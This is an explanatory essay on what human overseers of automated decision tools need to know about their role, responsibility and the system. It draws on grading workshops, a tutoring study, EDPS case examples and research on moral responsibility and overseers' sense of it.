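# What people who oversee AI decisions need to know about their role and about the system

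## People who check automated decisions and what they need to know

Hospitals can use software to search head CT scans for acute bleeding. The software highlights suspect regions and gives each scan a probability of bleeding. A radiologist then reviews the output, interprets the images and must quickly decide on treatment. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses this scenario as a worked example of human oversight, in which people monitor an automated system and intervene when it goes wrong.

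Suppose the software gives a scan a low probability of a bleed, but the radiologist thinks she can see a small one. She needs to know two things about her job: whether she is supposed to read every scan in full or only the ones the software flags, and who is responsible if she overrules the software and is wrong. She also needs to know how often the software misses bleeds of this size, which is a fact about the software as a whole, and what in this image led to the low probability, which is a fact about one scan.

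Benefit caseworkers, examiners and bank staff who grant credit all work with decision tools, which are systems that propose, rank or make decisions about cases, with or without machine learning. An overseer is the person an organisation assigns to check a tool's outputs while it is in use and to step in when needed. Lawmakers rely on overseers as a safeguard. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. But assigning an overseer does not in itself make the decisions better. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, and much of its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists optimistic assumptions about overseers, with cases in which they failed.

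### Three arrangements

*Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, records a talk in which the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg listed the forms human involvement can take. Three matter most here.

- The tool advises and the person decides. A judge receives a score for the risk of reoffending and weighs it alongside legal reasoning and her own knowledge of the case.
- The tool decides and the person approves each case. Nothing takes effect until someone signs.
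- The tool runs and the person monitors it. An operator watches a dashboard and camera feeds while warehouse robots pick items, and steps in when something looks wrong.

The judge and the warehouse operator are examples from *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026), which classifies arrangements by what would happen without the person. If the judge does not rule, or the approver does not sign, there is no decision, and Baum and Laux call such a person a gate. If the warehouse operator stops watching, the robots keep working, so the operator is only a switch. The difference between the two can be small. A well-known scale of automation places a computer that acts once a human approves directly beside one that acts unless a human vetoes it within a limited time. An overseer who does not know which kind of system she is working with cannot tell whether the output will go ahead if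 she does nothing.

Advice and approval both require a person to act before a decision takes effect, but they give her very different influence over the result. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, model the tool as a machine that pauses to put questions to a person, and they count a question as real only if different answers can lead to different outputs. In their example of a route planner, a driver who may only accept or reject a single route faces no real question, because she can only halt the process. A driver who picks from several routes answers one real question at the end, while one who settles the destination, the timing and the number of stops along the way answers many.

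It is not always obvious which arrangement an organisation has. The UK's Home Office uses a tool called IPIC to recommend the next immigration action to officials. In a statement quoted by the ICO, the UK's information regulator, the Home Office says that IPIC only makes recommendations, that a member of staff accepts or rejects each one, and that there are no targets for either. On that description, the tool advises. But the campaign group Privacy International found that officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one, and that they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. Under those conditions, an official with a backlog to clear is closer to approving the tool's decisions than to making her own.

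What the person needs to know depends on the arrangement. A judge who receives a score as advice needs to know how much weight it deserves and what has already gone into it. *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024) describes COMPAS, a risk score used in US criminal justice that draws on the defendant's criminal history. If a judge sees the score and then raises her estimate of the risk because of the same convictions, she counts them twice.

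Someone who approves each case needs to know what she is vouching for when she signs and which faults justify refusing. She also needs the case file, since she cannot check the tool's conclusion using only the tool's summary.

A person who monitors a running system doesn't look closely at most cases. She has to know what normal operation looks like, how to recognize trouble and how long she has to act. One working group at the seminar that Langer and colleagues describe considered a remote supervisor of self-driving vehicles, who is busy with other tasks until a vehicle requests help. The group wanted her to know the vehicle's type and location, the reason for the request and the possible courses of action before she takes over. A person who reviews cases afterwards has different needs. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight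 university tutors who read the logs of an AI learning assistant for 159 statistics students. The tutors' feedback could only shape later conversations, so they needed to know about recurring faults and where their feedback went.

Practice can also differ from the formal arrangement. In Barot's account of a German case, bank employees formally decided whether to grant credit but always relied on a score from the company SCHUFA. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice treated the score itself as an automated decision. Police officers in Durham, England, had the final say over custody or rehabilitation, but according to the EDPS they frequently followed the recommendation of a risk tool called HART. The EDPS advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on a tool's recommendations to organise oversight as if the tool ran on its own. That seems right, and it also affects what staff are told,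 since managers who think of a tool as a source of advice have little reason to explain how it fails.

### What counts as oversight

The working definition in Gaube and colleagues came out of the same seminar, held in 2025 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. They define human oversight as work that people take on deliberately to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular job. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or legal provisions call for it. Several people or organisations may share the work. Oversight is effective if it makes harms less likely and less severe.

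Deliberate oversight requires an organisation to designate overseers, train them and give them a place in its structure. A nurse who happens to notice a wrong result has done something useful, but this is not deliberate oversight, because nobody organised it.

Gaube and colleagues separate a task layer from an oversight layer. In the CT example, the task layer contains the software, the clinicians who use it and the clinical protocols. The oversight layer contains a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses and a safety officer who watches for drift, a change in the software's performance over time. One person can fill several of these roles. The front-line radiologist who corrects a report is both a user and an overseer of the software. She needs information about the scan on her screen, while the safety officer needs error trends over many patients, and neither would have much use for the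 other's information.

People in the oversight layer monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene. According to Gaube and colleagues, monitoring succeeds only if the relevant information is available and the overseer detects it and interprets it correctly. Most of what designers add to inform overseers, such as a confidence score or a highlighted region, makes information available but doesn't ensure that overseers notice it or interpret it correctly.

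Baum and Laux reserve "human oversight" for people outside the decision process who have real power to correct it. They do not count someone who must click "approve" for every decision and does so without genuine judgment. That exclusion is hard to dispute, but the definition leaves out too many people to be a good guide to who needs information. Baum and Laux themselves accept that one person may both take part in the process and oversee it, and that sometimes the only plausible overseer is already inside it. The EDPS (2026) takes a more practical approach in a checklist on human intervention. It wants organisations to define and document oversight clearly in all cases, and to make it more formal where the risk is higher.

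### Accepting and rejecting outputs

An overseer can fail by accepting the tool's output when it is wrong (over-reliance) or rejecting it when it is right (under-reliance). Appropriate reliance means accepting the output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

| | The person accepts | The person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| The tool is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| The tool is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

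An overseer can catch some of a tool's errors and still reduce the number of correct decisions. If a tool answers yes or no and is right in 90 of 100 cases, an overseer who accepts every output ends up with 90 correct decisions and catches no errors. An overseer who reverses 20 outputs, of which 5 were wrong and 15 were right, catches half of the tool's errors but ends up with 80 correct decisions. To improve on the tool, an overseer must reverse more wrong outputs than right ones.

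Experiments have found that people can rely on automated recommendations too much or too little. Barot, an analyst at the French data protection authority, reviews a 2021 study in which clinicians chose treatments for fictitious psychiatric patients. When the system's recommendation was wrong, clinicians who saw it did worse than clinicians who had no recommendation. Across all cases, the two groups performed about equally, and both did worse than the system alone. Barot also cites forecasting experiments from 2015 in which participants who had watched an algorithm make mistakes chose human forecasts instead, even though the human error rate was up to twice as high.

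The table needs a standard of correctness. The psychiatric study used an expert panel's judgment, but a parole or hiring decision may have no comparable standard. Counting acceptances is not enough to measure reliance. A Home Office manager who saw that staff accepted nearly every recommendation could not tell from that figure whether the tool was very good or the checking very poor.

### Knowing the role and knowing the system

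Role understanding means knowing what one must check, what one is responsible for and what one may change, and it is separate from understanding the tool. An engineer who built the CT software may know exactly which bleeds it misses but not whether a radiologist is allowed to overrule it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) lists the two kinds of understanding as distinct requirements. A working group in the report by Langer and colleagues suggested assessing overseers' knowledge of the domain, the AI model and the oversight task separately.

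The tutors in the three-month study did not fully understand their role, and they remained unsure whether their interventions mattered even after the researchers changed the interface to help them. The feedback went into the model only once, because the lecturer wanted to check its quality before students used a system shaped by it. An explanation of how the assistant composed its answers could not have settled the tutors' doubt.

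Information about the tool itself can be system-level or case-level. System-level information covers the tool's purpose, training data, accuracy and known weaknesses. Case-level information explains why the tool gave a particular output for a particular case. The EDPS recommends that tools give operators confidence scores and a clear rationale for each decision, both of which are case-level. But a radiologist can make little use of a 90 per cent score on one scan without knowing how often the software is right when it gives that score, which is system-level information.

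### How researchers find out what overseers need

Researchers mostly find out what overseers need to know by asking them, and they do this in several ways. In interviews, overseers describe their work and what they find lacking in it. Interviews are the easiest way to reach people with real experience, but they depend on memory and on insight into one's own judgment, which may be poor. Barot describes a 2019 experiment in which participants estimated the risk of reoffending with an algorithm's help but could not evaluate their own performance or the algorithm's.

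Thinking aloud doesn't rely on memory, because the participant says what she is looking at and wondering about as she works through cases. But talking can slow her down or make her more careful than usual, and she won't mention influences she doesn't notice.

Co-design workshops go further and have people build something. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues had participants check an AI system's grading for 20 minutes, reflect on it individually, and sort their notes into groups on a shared diagram. In a second session, the participants built a paper mock-up of the interface they wanted. Drawing a screen forces people to choose what to include in a way that a wish list does not, because everything has to fit. However, participants learn little from 20 minutes of a staged task about what they would want in their third month of doing the work.

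The tutoring study was meant to fill that gap. It took place during the tutors' actual job and included twelve weekly meetings, two workshops and four rounds of questionnaires. Faas and colleagues acknowledge that working in this depth limited them to eight people and one task, too few for statistical tests. They also put six interface changes into use, with mixed success. Tutors valued a filter for choosing which conversations to review and a feature for sharing with colleagues. The questionnaires covered psychological needs, the character of the work and the usability of the interface. They measured how tutors experienced the job, so better scores would not show that tutors spotted more bad answers.

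All of these methods record what people say they want to know. Researchers can test whether people understand the information once they have it, but understanding it may not lead to better decisions. Gaube and colleagues conclude from earlier research that explanations and transparency "do not guarantee meaningful understanding or reliable intervention". What people say about advice can also differ from what they do with it. In a 2021 experiment that Barot summarises, doctors made diagnoses using advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human, although humans had written all of it. The more expert doctors rated the advice lower when it was labelled as AI, but their diagnoses were still better with good advice and worse with bad advice, whichever label it carried.

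To find out whether a feature helps overseers, a researcher has to give it to some of them and not others, include cases where the tool is known to be wrong, and count how many of the tool's outputs each group accepts and rejects.

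## Knowing what the task is

Many overseers used to do the AI system's task themselves. A tutor who checks a system's marks has usually marked tests by hand, and she may well check the system's work by marking every answer again. This would give her a full set of her own marks, but her job as overseer is to judge whether the system's marks can stand and which of them need to change. She may have to re-mark some answers to do that, but she can also look at how the marks are distributed or compare answers that contain the same mistake.

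The move from doing a job to checking a machine that does it is older than AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites Bainbridge's 1983 account of the "ironies of automation", in which automation leaves people with the hardest tasks, takes away the practice that keeps them good at those tasks, and has them monitor the rest, which people do badly. Knowledge workers who verify AI-written content now face something similar, although the evidence for this shift comes from experiments and early adopters, not the labour market as a whole.

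### The grading workshops

In their 2025 workshops, Faas and colleagues had twelve people with grading experience oversee an AI grader. There were four groups of three, two of computer science students and two of psychology researchers. Hardly any had used AI for grading. They had 20 minutes and received 41 printed answers to each of two exercises, along with a sample solution and the points that OpenAI's o4-mini had awarded. The psychology answers came from real exams, and o4-mini had written the programming answers. The researchers had prompted the model to return only points, so participants saw no reasons for the marks.

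One programming question shows what checking a single mark involved. Students were given a short function that keeps subtracting 2 from a number until it reaches exactly 5, and they had to work out for which numbers it stops. The solution is the odd numbers from 5 upwards, because an even number such as 6 goes to 4 and then carries on down forever. One answer gave all numbers from 5 upwards, and the AI awarded it 0 points out of 2. To check that mark, a participant had to notice that the answer didn't limit the numbers to odd ones, and then decide whether a half-right answer deserved any points. The marking scheme offered one point for saying when the function stops and one for saying when it doesn't, with no rule on partial credit. A strict marker would agree with the zero, but a lenient one could have defended a higher mark, since the researchers had asked o4-mini to write answers worth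 at least half marks.

Most participants, in all four groups, began by marking every answer themselves and comparing their mark with the AI's. All four groups later judged this unworkable. One psychologist pointed out that you still had to read and assess everything, and then compare the marks as well.

Reflecting afterwards, participants came up with other approaches. Two groups wanted to find points that the AI had awarded unjustly, by working out what it was good and bad at and then checking only part of the pile. They would have started with zeros, full marks and unusual answers. One of the computer science groups looked for students whom the AI had marked so harshly that they failed. The remaining approach was to check whatever was easiest or most entertaining, so as to finish fast and have fun. That is hard to defend as oversight, since the easiest answers to check are probably the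 ones the AI is least likely to get wrong. However, the researchers had asked participants to consider how enjoyable each strategy would be.

Two members of the same computer science group checked the AI's grades differently. One concentrated on answers with full marks, which seemed efficient, but felt bad because the only possible correction was to take points away. The other looked for students who might fail because of an AI error, reasoning that a few extra points do no harm, and had a better experience than the rest of the group. Both approaches were reasonable, but a student's result would have depended on who checked the paper.

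Participants reported mostly unpleasant feelings, including frustration, confusion, boredom and stress, and some felt useless. All four groups felt unsupported by the AI, and three described the checking as extra work. One group linked its discomfort to feeling responsible for any errors. But one psychology group was satisfied with the AI's marks on one exercise, though it couldn't follow them on the other, and a participant in the other psychology group felt safer sharing the decision. The negative reports should be discounted somewhat, because the researchers had told everyone beforehand that oversight can be tiring and frustrating and that people tend not to improve an AI system's accuracy.

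### Under fifteen seconds an answer

Nobody could have reviewed all 82 answers properly in 20 minutes. That left 14.6 seconds to read each answer, compare it with the sample solution, decide on a mark and compare that mark with the AI's. In the scenario that the researchers described to participants, the professor had allowed 20 minutes for a test with four questions and 40 students, which would leave 7.5 seconds per answer.

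Suppose a careful check takes a minute. The overseer can check 20 of the 82 answers, and somebody has to decide which 20. Suppose also that the AI has marked 8 of the 82 wrongly.

She could draw the 20 at random. On average she would find two of the eight errors, and there is about a one in ten chance that she would find none. A random sample gives the professor a rough estimate of how often the AI is wrong, which helps him decide whether to use it at all, but about six students would still have the wrong marks.

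She could spend the time on borderline cases instead. Each student has two answers, so 20 checks would cover the ten students just below the pass mark, and none of them would then fail because of an AI error. She would not catch errors in higher marks, including any undeserved passes. If students care most about passing, this is probably the best use of 20 minutes.

Or she could search for a pattern. If she notices twice that the AI gives no marks for half-right conditions, she can pull out every answer with the same mistake or ask for them all to be marked again. This could correct most of the eight errors if they have a common cause, but hardly any if they don't. She also needs to know where to look. The participants planned to check zeros and full marks because they guessed that the AI did worse there, but nothing in their materials supported this.

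An overseer who is asked only to "check the grades" can't know which of these jobs the professor wants, so she could do any one of them well and still disappoint him.

### What the participants asked for

Faas and colleagues drew four requirements from the discussions. Participants wanted to clearly understand their role and its responsibilities, to understand what the AI could do and how it reached its marks, to contribute something meaningful, and to have contact with other people and with the AI.

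Their paper mock-ups were more specific about the role. Two groups left out buttons for accepting or rejecting individual marks, because a button beside every answer suggests that every answer needs a decision. They provided only a button for finishing the whole task. One psychology group separated detecting errors from correcting them. Its members preferred to postpone corrections because they expected that changing marks would draw them back into their old job of grading. Another suggestion was that overseers ask the AI to evaluate the tests again with extra instructions instead of changing any marks themselves. All four groups added ways to sort or group the answers, and some added reminders to take a break or to stop after a certain time.

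Without an accept button, there may be no record of which marks a person looked at, so a professor who later receives a complaint could not tell whether anyone had reviewed the mark. The workshops did not explore this problem. Separating detection from correction seems the safer idea, provided that someone has time set aside to make the corrections.

To understand the AI, participants wanted to see its general grading policy, the parts of each answer that decided the grade, and confidence scores. Other ideas were aimed more at making the work bearable. One group invented a "Board of Shame" for sharing odd answers with fellow tutors, and another drew a penguin that danced when a good answer appeared.

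Faas and colleagues then matched these findings to SMART, Parker and Knight's 2024 model of good work. The model describes good work as stimulating, offering mastery, autonomous, relational and tolerable. They also derived twelve considerations for people who design oversight interfaces.

| Characteristic of the work | What the designer should consider | Example from the grading task |
|---|---|---|
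| Stimulating | Variety of skills; meaningfulness of the oversight | A separate area for borderline cases, so that no student fails unjustly |
| Mastery | Understanding of the AI; understanding of the role; feedback on progress and effect | A button for changing a grade but none for accepting it |
| Autonomous | Freedom over when to act; freedom over how to monitor and intervene | Saving a test for later; choosing which tests to review |
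| Relational | Relationships with peers, with the people affected and with the AI | Sharing interesting answers; adding encouraging comments for students |
| Tolerable | Avoiding overload; separating the overseer's tasks from the AI's | Asking the AI to mark a test again instead of doing it oneself |

The considerations can conflict. A counter showing how many tests remain unchecked gives overseers feedback, but it may also push them back towards checking everything. Participants valued being free to decide when to act, yet limited that freedom in their designs to keep their role clear. Faas and colleagues offer these considerations as points for reflection, not as rules, and the evidence supports little more than that. SMART links work design to motivation and job satisfaction, but the workshops did not test whether a more satisfying interface leads people to catch more errors.

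### Why they regraded

One explanation for the regrading is that nobody had properly specified the task. If an organisation asks someone to check a tool's decisions without telling her which ones to check, what faults to look for, or what to do when she finds one, she has to work out the rest herself, and the procedure she knows best is the one from her old job. This would explain why people from two disciplines all started the same way, and why two members of one group looked for opposite kinds of error.

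The workshop materials also suggest a simpler explanation. The researchers introduced the session as overseeing an automated grading system, but their instructions for the exercise were mixed. They asked participants to imagine being a tutor and told them, "Your job is to grade a test", then explained that the system had already awarded the points and a person only needed to check them. Some participants may have taken the sentence about grading literally.

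One psychologist understood the role but regraded the answers anyway, which fits neither explanation. "I was aware that I should oversee the AI", this participant recalled, but the way the answers were formatted brought back old habits from marking exams. If this is common, clearer instructions won't be enough, and designers will have to stop giving overseers answers formatted like exams.

Regrading may also have been a sensible way to start, because participants had no figures on the model's accuracy and marking some answers themselves was one way to find out how good it was. In *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke give another reason to regrade. They write that when a system carries out both the analysis and the choice, the person starts from the output and reasons backwards to see whether it makes sense.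 This can bias her judgment, and she risks becoming a passive supervisor. Researchers have proposed that she make her own judgment before she sees the system's. Regrading comes close to that, although in the workshops the AI's points were already on the page. Holmberg and colleagues offer a conceptual argument and no new data, but it seems right that an independent mark is a good check on one doubtful answer, though 20 minutes is too short to do this for 82 answers.

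On balance, the lack of a precise task explains the conflicting goals better than it explains the regrading. The study cannot settle this because no group received a precise task for comparison. A better test would give half the participants a specific task, such as checking the ten students just below the pass mark, and the other half the general request.

Faas and colleagues did not measure how many errors participants caught, so participants who called regrading inefficient were referring to time and effort. The regraders may have found more wrong marks per minute than anyone who picked out special cases. The participants were also students and researchers from the research team's own institutions, or former tutors there, trying an unfamiliar job for 20 minutes. Professional examiners with years of practice might have a settled routine for checking, or might regrade even more persistently.

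### Whether knowing the AI would have helped

A member of one psychology group thought it was hard to concentrate on overseeing the system because they knew so little about it. This participant thought more information would have made the shift from grading to overseeing easier.

This is plausible, because participants who knew that the AI rarely gave partial credit would have had a reason to start with low marks and leave most of the others alone. Without that knowledge, every answer is equally suspect, and checking all of them seems the only responsible choice. But this was one person's guess afterwards, and all four groups lacked the information, so no comparison can test it. Knowing the AI's weaknesses would also not have told the two computer scientists whether to look for students with too many points or too few.

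The tutors whom Faas and colleagues followed for three months are a useful comparison because their task was in some respects more clearly defined. Each tutor had to review at least five of the learning assistant's conversations a week, identify undesirable behaviour and write feedback on it. They also had less of an old job to fall back on, since they were reading finished conversations rather than helping the students in them. Even so, they said in the first weekly meetings that the goal was unclear, and were still saying so after twelve weeks. One tutor realised they had treated something as a problem in one chat and taken the opposite view in another. Some made up their own guidelines. By the second workshop, the tutors were asking for shared guidance so that everyone would be "on the same page".

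The researchers call this "a normative gap, not an informational one". Nobody had decided how the assistant ought to behave, such as how much of the solution a hint may give away. An interface can display an agreed standard and show tutors where they disagree, but the teaching team or whoever else is responsible has to choose the standard. Otherwise, whichever tutor opens the conversation has to choose. The tutors did also want to understand the AI better, and one believed that effective intervention depended on it. But knowing more about how the assistant composes its hints would not have settled how much a hint should reveal. The missing rule on partial credit is a smaller example of the same gap.

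The tutors' goal was still unclear to them after three months of practice, which counters the objection that workshop participants were confused only because they were new to the job.

### Managers who oversee AI in operations

Managers who use AI to set prices or forecast demand may not agree on what overseeing it means. Salgado-Criado (2025), in *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed ten executives at airlines, hotels, banks and retailers in Spain between March and May 2023. Only those in banking were responsible for applications that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk. Some of the executives understood oversight as active decision-making, and others as monitoring and handling exceptions.

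Salgado-Criado distinguished control from oversight to give his interviewees a common vocabulary. Control covers the parts of an organisation that directly steer what happens, such as the staff and procedures that run a factory. Oversight checks whether the control is working and can change or withdraw it, as a quality assurance committee does. Like Baum and Laux, he does not count someone who takes part in every decision as an overseer. A tutor who marks all 82 answers again has in effect rejoined the grading, which leaves no one overseeing it. The distinction is useful, but because he introduced it to the interviewees himself, its prominence in his results is not evidence that managers naturally think this way.

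These managers can't go back to their old job because there are too many decisions. Salgado-Criado describes a hotel chain whose system sets a price every day for each rate, room type, hotel and future date. A chain with 50 hotels, five room types and three rates that prices a year ahead would set 273,750 prices a day. Nobody will try to redo that by hand, so people look only at the prices the system flags as exceptional. The 82 exam answers were more awkward, because checking them all seemed possible but there wasn't enough time to do it.

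Managers also know better what they are checking for. The hotels track revenue per available room, occupancy and customer satisfaction, and interviewees stressed that every objective needs a measure. Managers can even change the objective, whereas the graders could not change the marking scheme. A data science director at a retail chain said that the company's algorithm maximises profit margins, but that staff change the model directly when stores need to clear excess stock.

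The interviews also make the regrading seem more reasonable. According to Salgado-Criado, overseers examine many cases in detail when a model is new, then move to aggregate figures once it has proved reliable. The risk shifts from relying on the model too little to relying on it too much. On this reading, the workshop participants were behaving as managers do with a new system, and the session ended before they could reach a later stage.

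The comparison is limited because these executives oversee whole applications, often from some distance, and a mispriced hotel room matters less than a wrongly failed student. They were also describing their own practice, and the study did not test whether their oversight catches errors.

### Spelling out the task

A well-specified task might look like the hiring example in Gaube and colleagues, where one part of the software transcribes what applicants say and another evaluates them. The main risk in the specification is that the transcription makes more errors for certain applicants and under certain technical conditions, which makes the evaluation unreliable in those cases. The specification also gives each overseer different powers. An overseer who follows applications in real time may ignore the AI's evaluation and assess the applicant independently. Another, who watches the whole system,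 may warn the others and stop the evaluation software. A compliance overseer may do the same and also suggest ways to fix unfairness.

In this scheme, the overseer redoes the task for an individual applicant once she has a reason to doubt the output. This is much more guidance than the graders or the tutors had. But the example still leaves the decision to intervene to each overseer's training, duties and discretion, so two overseers could disagree about whether the same garbled transcript was bad enough to require intervention.

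*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) comes closest to testing whether clearer requirements help people catch more errors. In its three user studies, participants checked the work of an AI agent that carries out tasks on a computer. With the usual display, a long list of the agent's steps with summaries in between, they missed small errors that had a large effect. The researchers then built an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. The requirements described only what the agent had to deliver, so the result does not rule out a benefit from clearer instructions about the role of the person checking it.

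## Knowing what one is responsible for and what one may change

An overseer may know exactly which errors to look for and still not know whether she may correct one, or what will happen to her if her correction turns out to be wrong. People tend to call all of this her "responsibility", but the word covers four separate things:

- The duty to check is the work her employer gives her, such as reading each file before a decision goes out.
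- The authority to override is her power to change or reject the tool's output.
- Moral responsibility is a matter of whether she deserves praise or blame for the outcome.
- Legal liability is a matter of whether a court or regulator can make her or her employer answer for the outcome, for instance by paying damages.

An employer can create a duty or grant authority by writing it into a job description, but this doesn't make someone morally responsible, because blame depends on what that person could have known and done. The law determines liability, and it differs between countries and fields.

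A benefits clerk may have to sign every letter that a tool drafts, without being allowed to hold any back. If she notices that a letter wrongly cuts a family's payments, she has done her duty to check but has no authority to stop it. She is hardly to blame for the cut, although she may be to blame for saying nothing if she could have told her manager. Her signature might still count against her in court, even though it had no effect on the family's payments.

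According to the EDPS, public employment offices in Poland used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers had formal authority to override the category. But some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities, which left their advisers responsible for supervising an algorithm they could not correct.

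### Two assumptions about operators

The EDPS uses the Polish case, among many others, to challenge optimistic assumptions about oversight, such as the assumption that operators have the authority to decide. Even an operator with a working override button may be afraid to use it in case the tool is right, or may feel unqualified to challenge a system that handles specialised data.

The EDPS's example is the algorithm that Ofqual, the UK exams regulator, used to standardise school grades in 2020. About 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An external advisory group appeared to provide oversight but had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. The example fits only loosely, because the group advised on the whole system and did not check individual grades.

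Many organisations give operators no protocol for intervening, so operators are unsure whether their employer expects or even allows them to challenge an output. In the Basque Country, police use a tool that estimates the risk of severe violence by a partner, and judges later received it too. Judges and officers reportedly had too little training to interpret the scores and did not know how to weigh them in their decisions.

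The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) wants organisations to teach operators which actions they may take, how to take back control from the system, and which errors matter most. A bank may most want to avoid blocking legitimate payments, while a hospital may most want to avoid missing a cancer.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes four conditions that an overseer needs to meet to reduce a system's risks.

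Causal power means an overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A person beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone who oversees a university admissions tool may only need to be able to disregard its recommendation. A stop button that doesn't work is a pseudo-option, to use Sterz and colleagues' term, and so is an objection form that nobody reads.

Epistemic access means that the overseer knows enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, how she can intervene and what would happen if she did. She doesn't need perfect knowledge.

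An overseer has self-control if she can choose any of the actions open to her and carry it out. She may lack it if she has not slept, or if she is watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles on a shift so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.

An overseer has fitting intentions if she wants to do the job properly. A racist who oversees university admissions could have the other three and use them to reject good candidates. Most failures of intention are probably less extreme. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, an automated system compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and sent out debt notices. The EDPS writes that employees were formally responsible for reviewing the notices and in theory had the power and understanding to override them. It adds that many processed the notices without proper review because internal targets rewarded volume.

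*Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (Crafa and Scantamburlo, 2025) suggests that people can cultivate better intentions through practice. In three pilot sessions, participants wrote down the risks of an AI application, picked the one they thought most critical, and read it aloud while the others listened and took notes. Such exercises might help an overseer who has forgotten what her job is for, but they would not have changed the Robodebt targets.

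### Is an effective overseer a morally responsible one?

Sterz and colleagues conclude from the four conditions that an overseer is effective if and only if she is morally responsible and has fitting intentions.

1. The main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, so an overseer is effective if she reliably reduces it.
2. She reliably reduces risk if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.
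3. A person is morally responsible for something if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control with regard to it.

Three of the conditions for effectiveness are exactly the conditions for moral responsibility. One can therefore replace them with "morally responsible", and the conclusion follows, so any doubt must be about the premises.

Sterz and colleagues treat reducing risk as the purpose of oversight, which is partly a choice about what to study. They accept that oversight can have other purposes, such as accuracy or accountability. A welfare office, for example, might want a human overseer so that claimants have someone to argue with, even if she prevents few errors. Their argument is less useful in such cases.

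Reliable oversight seems to require all four conditions. Someone who rejects outputs at random will stop a few errors, but only by luck. Fitting intentions are the most doubtful requirement, because an official who doesn't care about claimants but fears an audit may check as carefully as one who does care. Sterz and colleagues could answer that this official would check carefully only as long as the audits continued.

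It is less clear that the four conditions are enough. A radiologist may have authority, information, alertness and goodwill and still miss a small bleed. Her hospital could conclude that her knowledge was not "sufficient", but if the only way to find that out is to see whether she catches the error, the hospital cannot use the definition to identify effective radiologists in advance. Sterz and colleagues defend leaving the required levels of knowledge and power vague because they differ between systems. The conditions are therefore more useful for working out why oversight failed than for guaranteeing that it will succeed.

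The definition of moral responsibility requires that a person "has sufficient knowledge", which, read literally, excuses people who are ignorant through their own fault. A caseworker who signs files without reading them does not know that one contains an error. She would therefore lack epistemic access and not be responsible, yet most people would blame her precisely because she didn't read the file. The obvious repair is to count knowledge that was within her reach, since the file was on her desk. This departs a little from the wording, but it preserves the conclusion that she had access and was responsible, and that her oversight failed because she did not intend to do the job properly.

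With that repair the argument holds up reasonably well, and it implies that an organisation cannot justify a powerless overseer by saying that at least somebody is accountable. A Polish adviser whose manager prohibited overrides was not morally responsible for a wrong category, and her presence did not protect the job seeker. The manager may well have been responsible, since Sterz and colleagues allow several people to share responsibility for the same risk. They warn against applying their definition to law, where concepts of responsibility vary widely.

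### Fewer choices in a drone experiment

Feeling responsible is different from being responsible. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how an overseer's feeling of responsibility changes when an AI narrows her choices. They recruited 280 people online and analysed data from 274. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos from an autonomous delivery drone. Thirty seconds into each video, a sound signalled a critical situation, such as bad weather. When the video stopped, six possible actions appeared, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

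The researchers divided participants into four groups. One group could select any of the six actions. For the others, a simulated AI greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe and left four, two or one available. It never removed the correct action, but in the last round every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced at least one crash. Participants then rated their own responsibility, and that of the AI and its developer, on a seven-point scale.

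People who could select only one action felt less responsible than people who could select two, four or six. They also felt that they had known less and contributed less to what happened. Having more than two actions to choose from made no significant difference to these ratings. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly between the groups. The one-action group made better decisions, as expected, since the only action they could select was the right one. Decision quality did not differ significantly between the other groups. Participants rejected all the actions in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions.

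Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without making overseers feel less responsible, as long as a meaningful choice remains. They also point out that the AI's restrictions improved performance only when they left the overseer nothing to decide, which makes it hard to say what purpose the human serves.

No action could have prevented the crash in the last round, so by the standard of Sterz and colleagues nobody had causal power over it. If participants with several options were thinking of that crash when they gave their ratings, they felt responsible for something they could not have changed. A designer could exploit this by offering overseers a choice that makes no difference, and Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices. But the groups with more options also made more wrong decisions in the first nine rounds, so they may have felt more responsible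 because they had more mistakes to regret.

Most participants were not drone experts, and no real drone was at risk. A professional who could lose her licence might feel responsible even if she had only one button to press.

### The moral crumple zone

People may also blame an overseer for things she could not control. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a complex system's failure despite having limited control over the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, the person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

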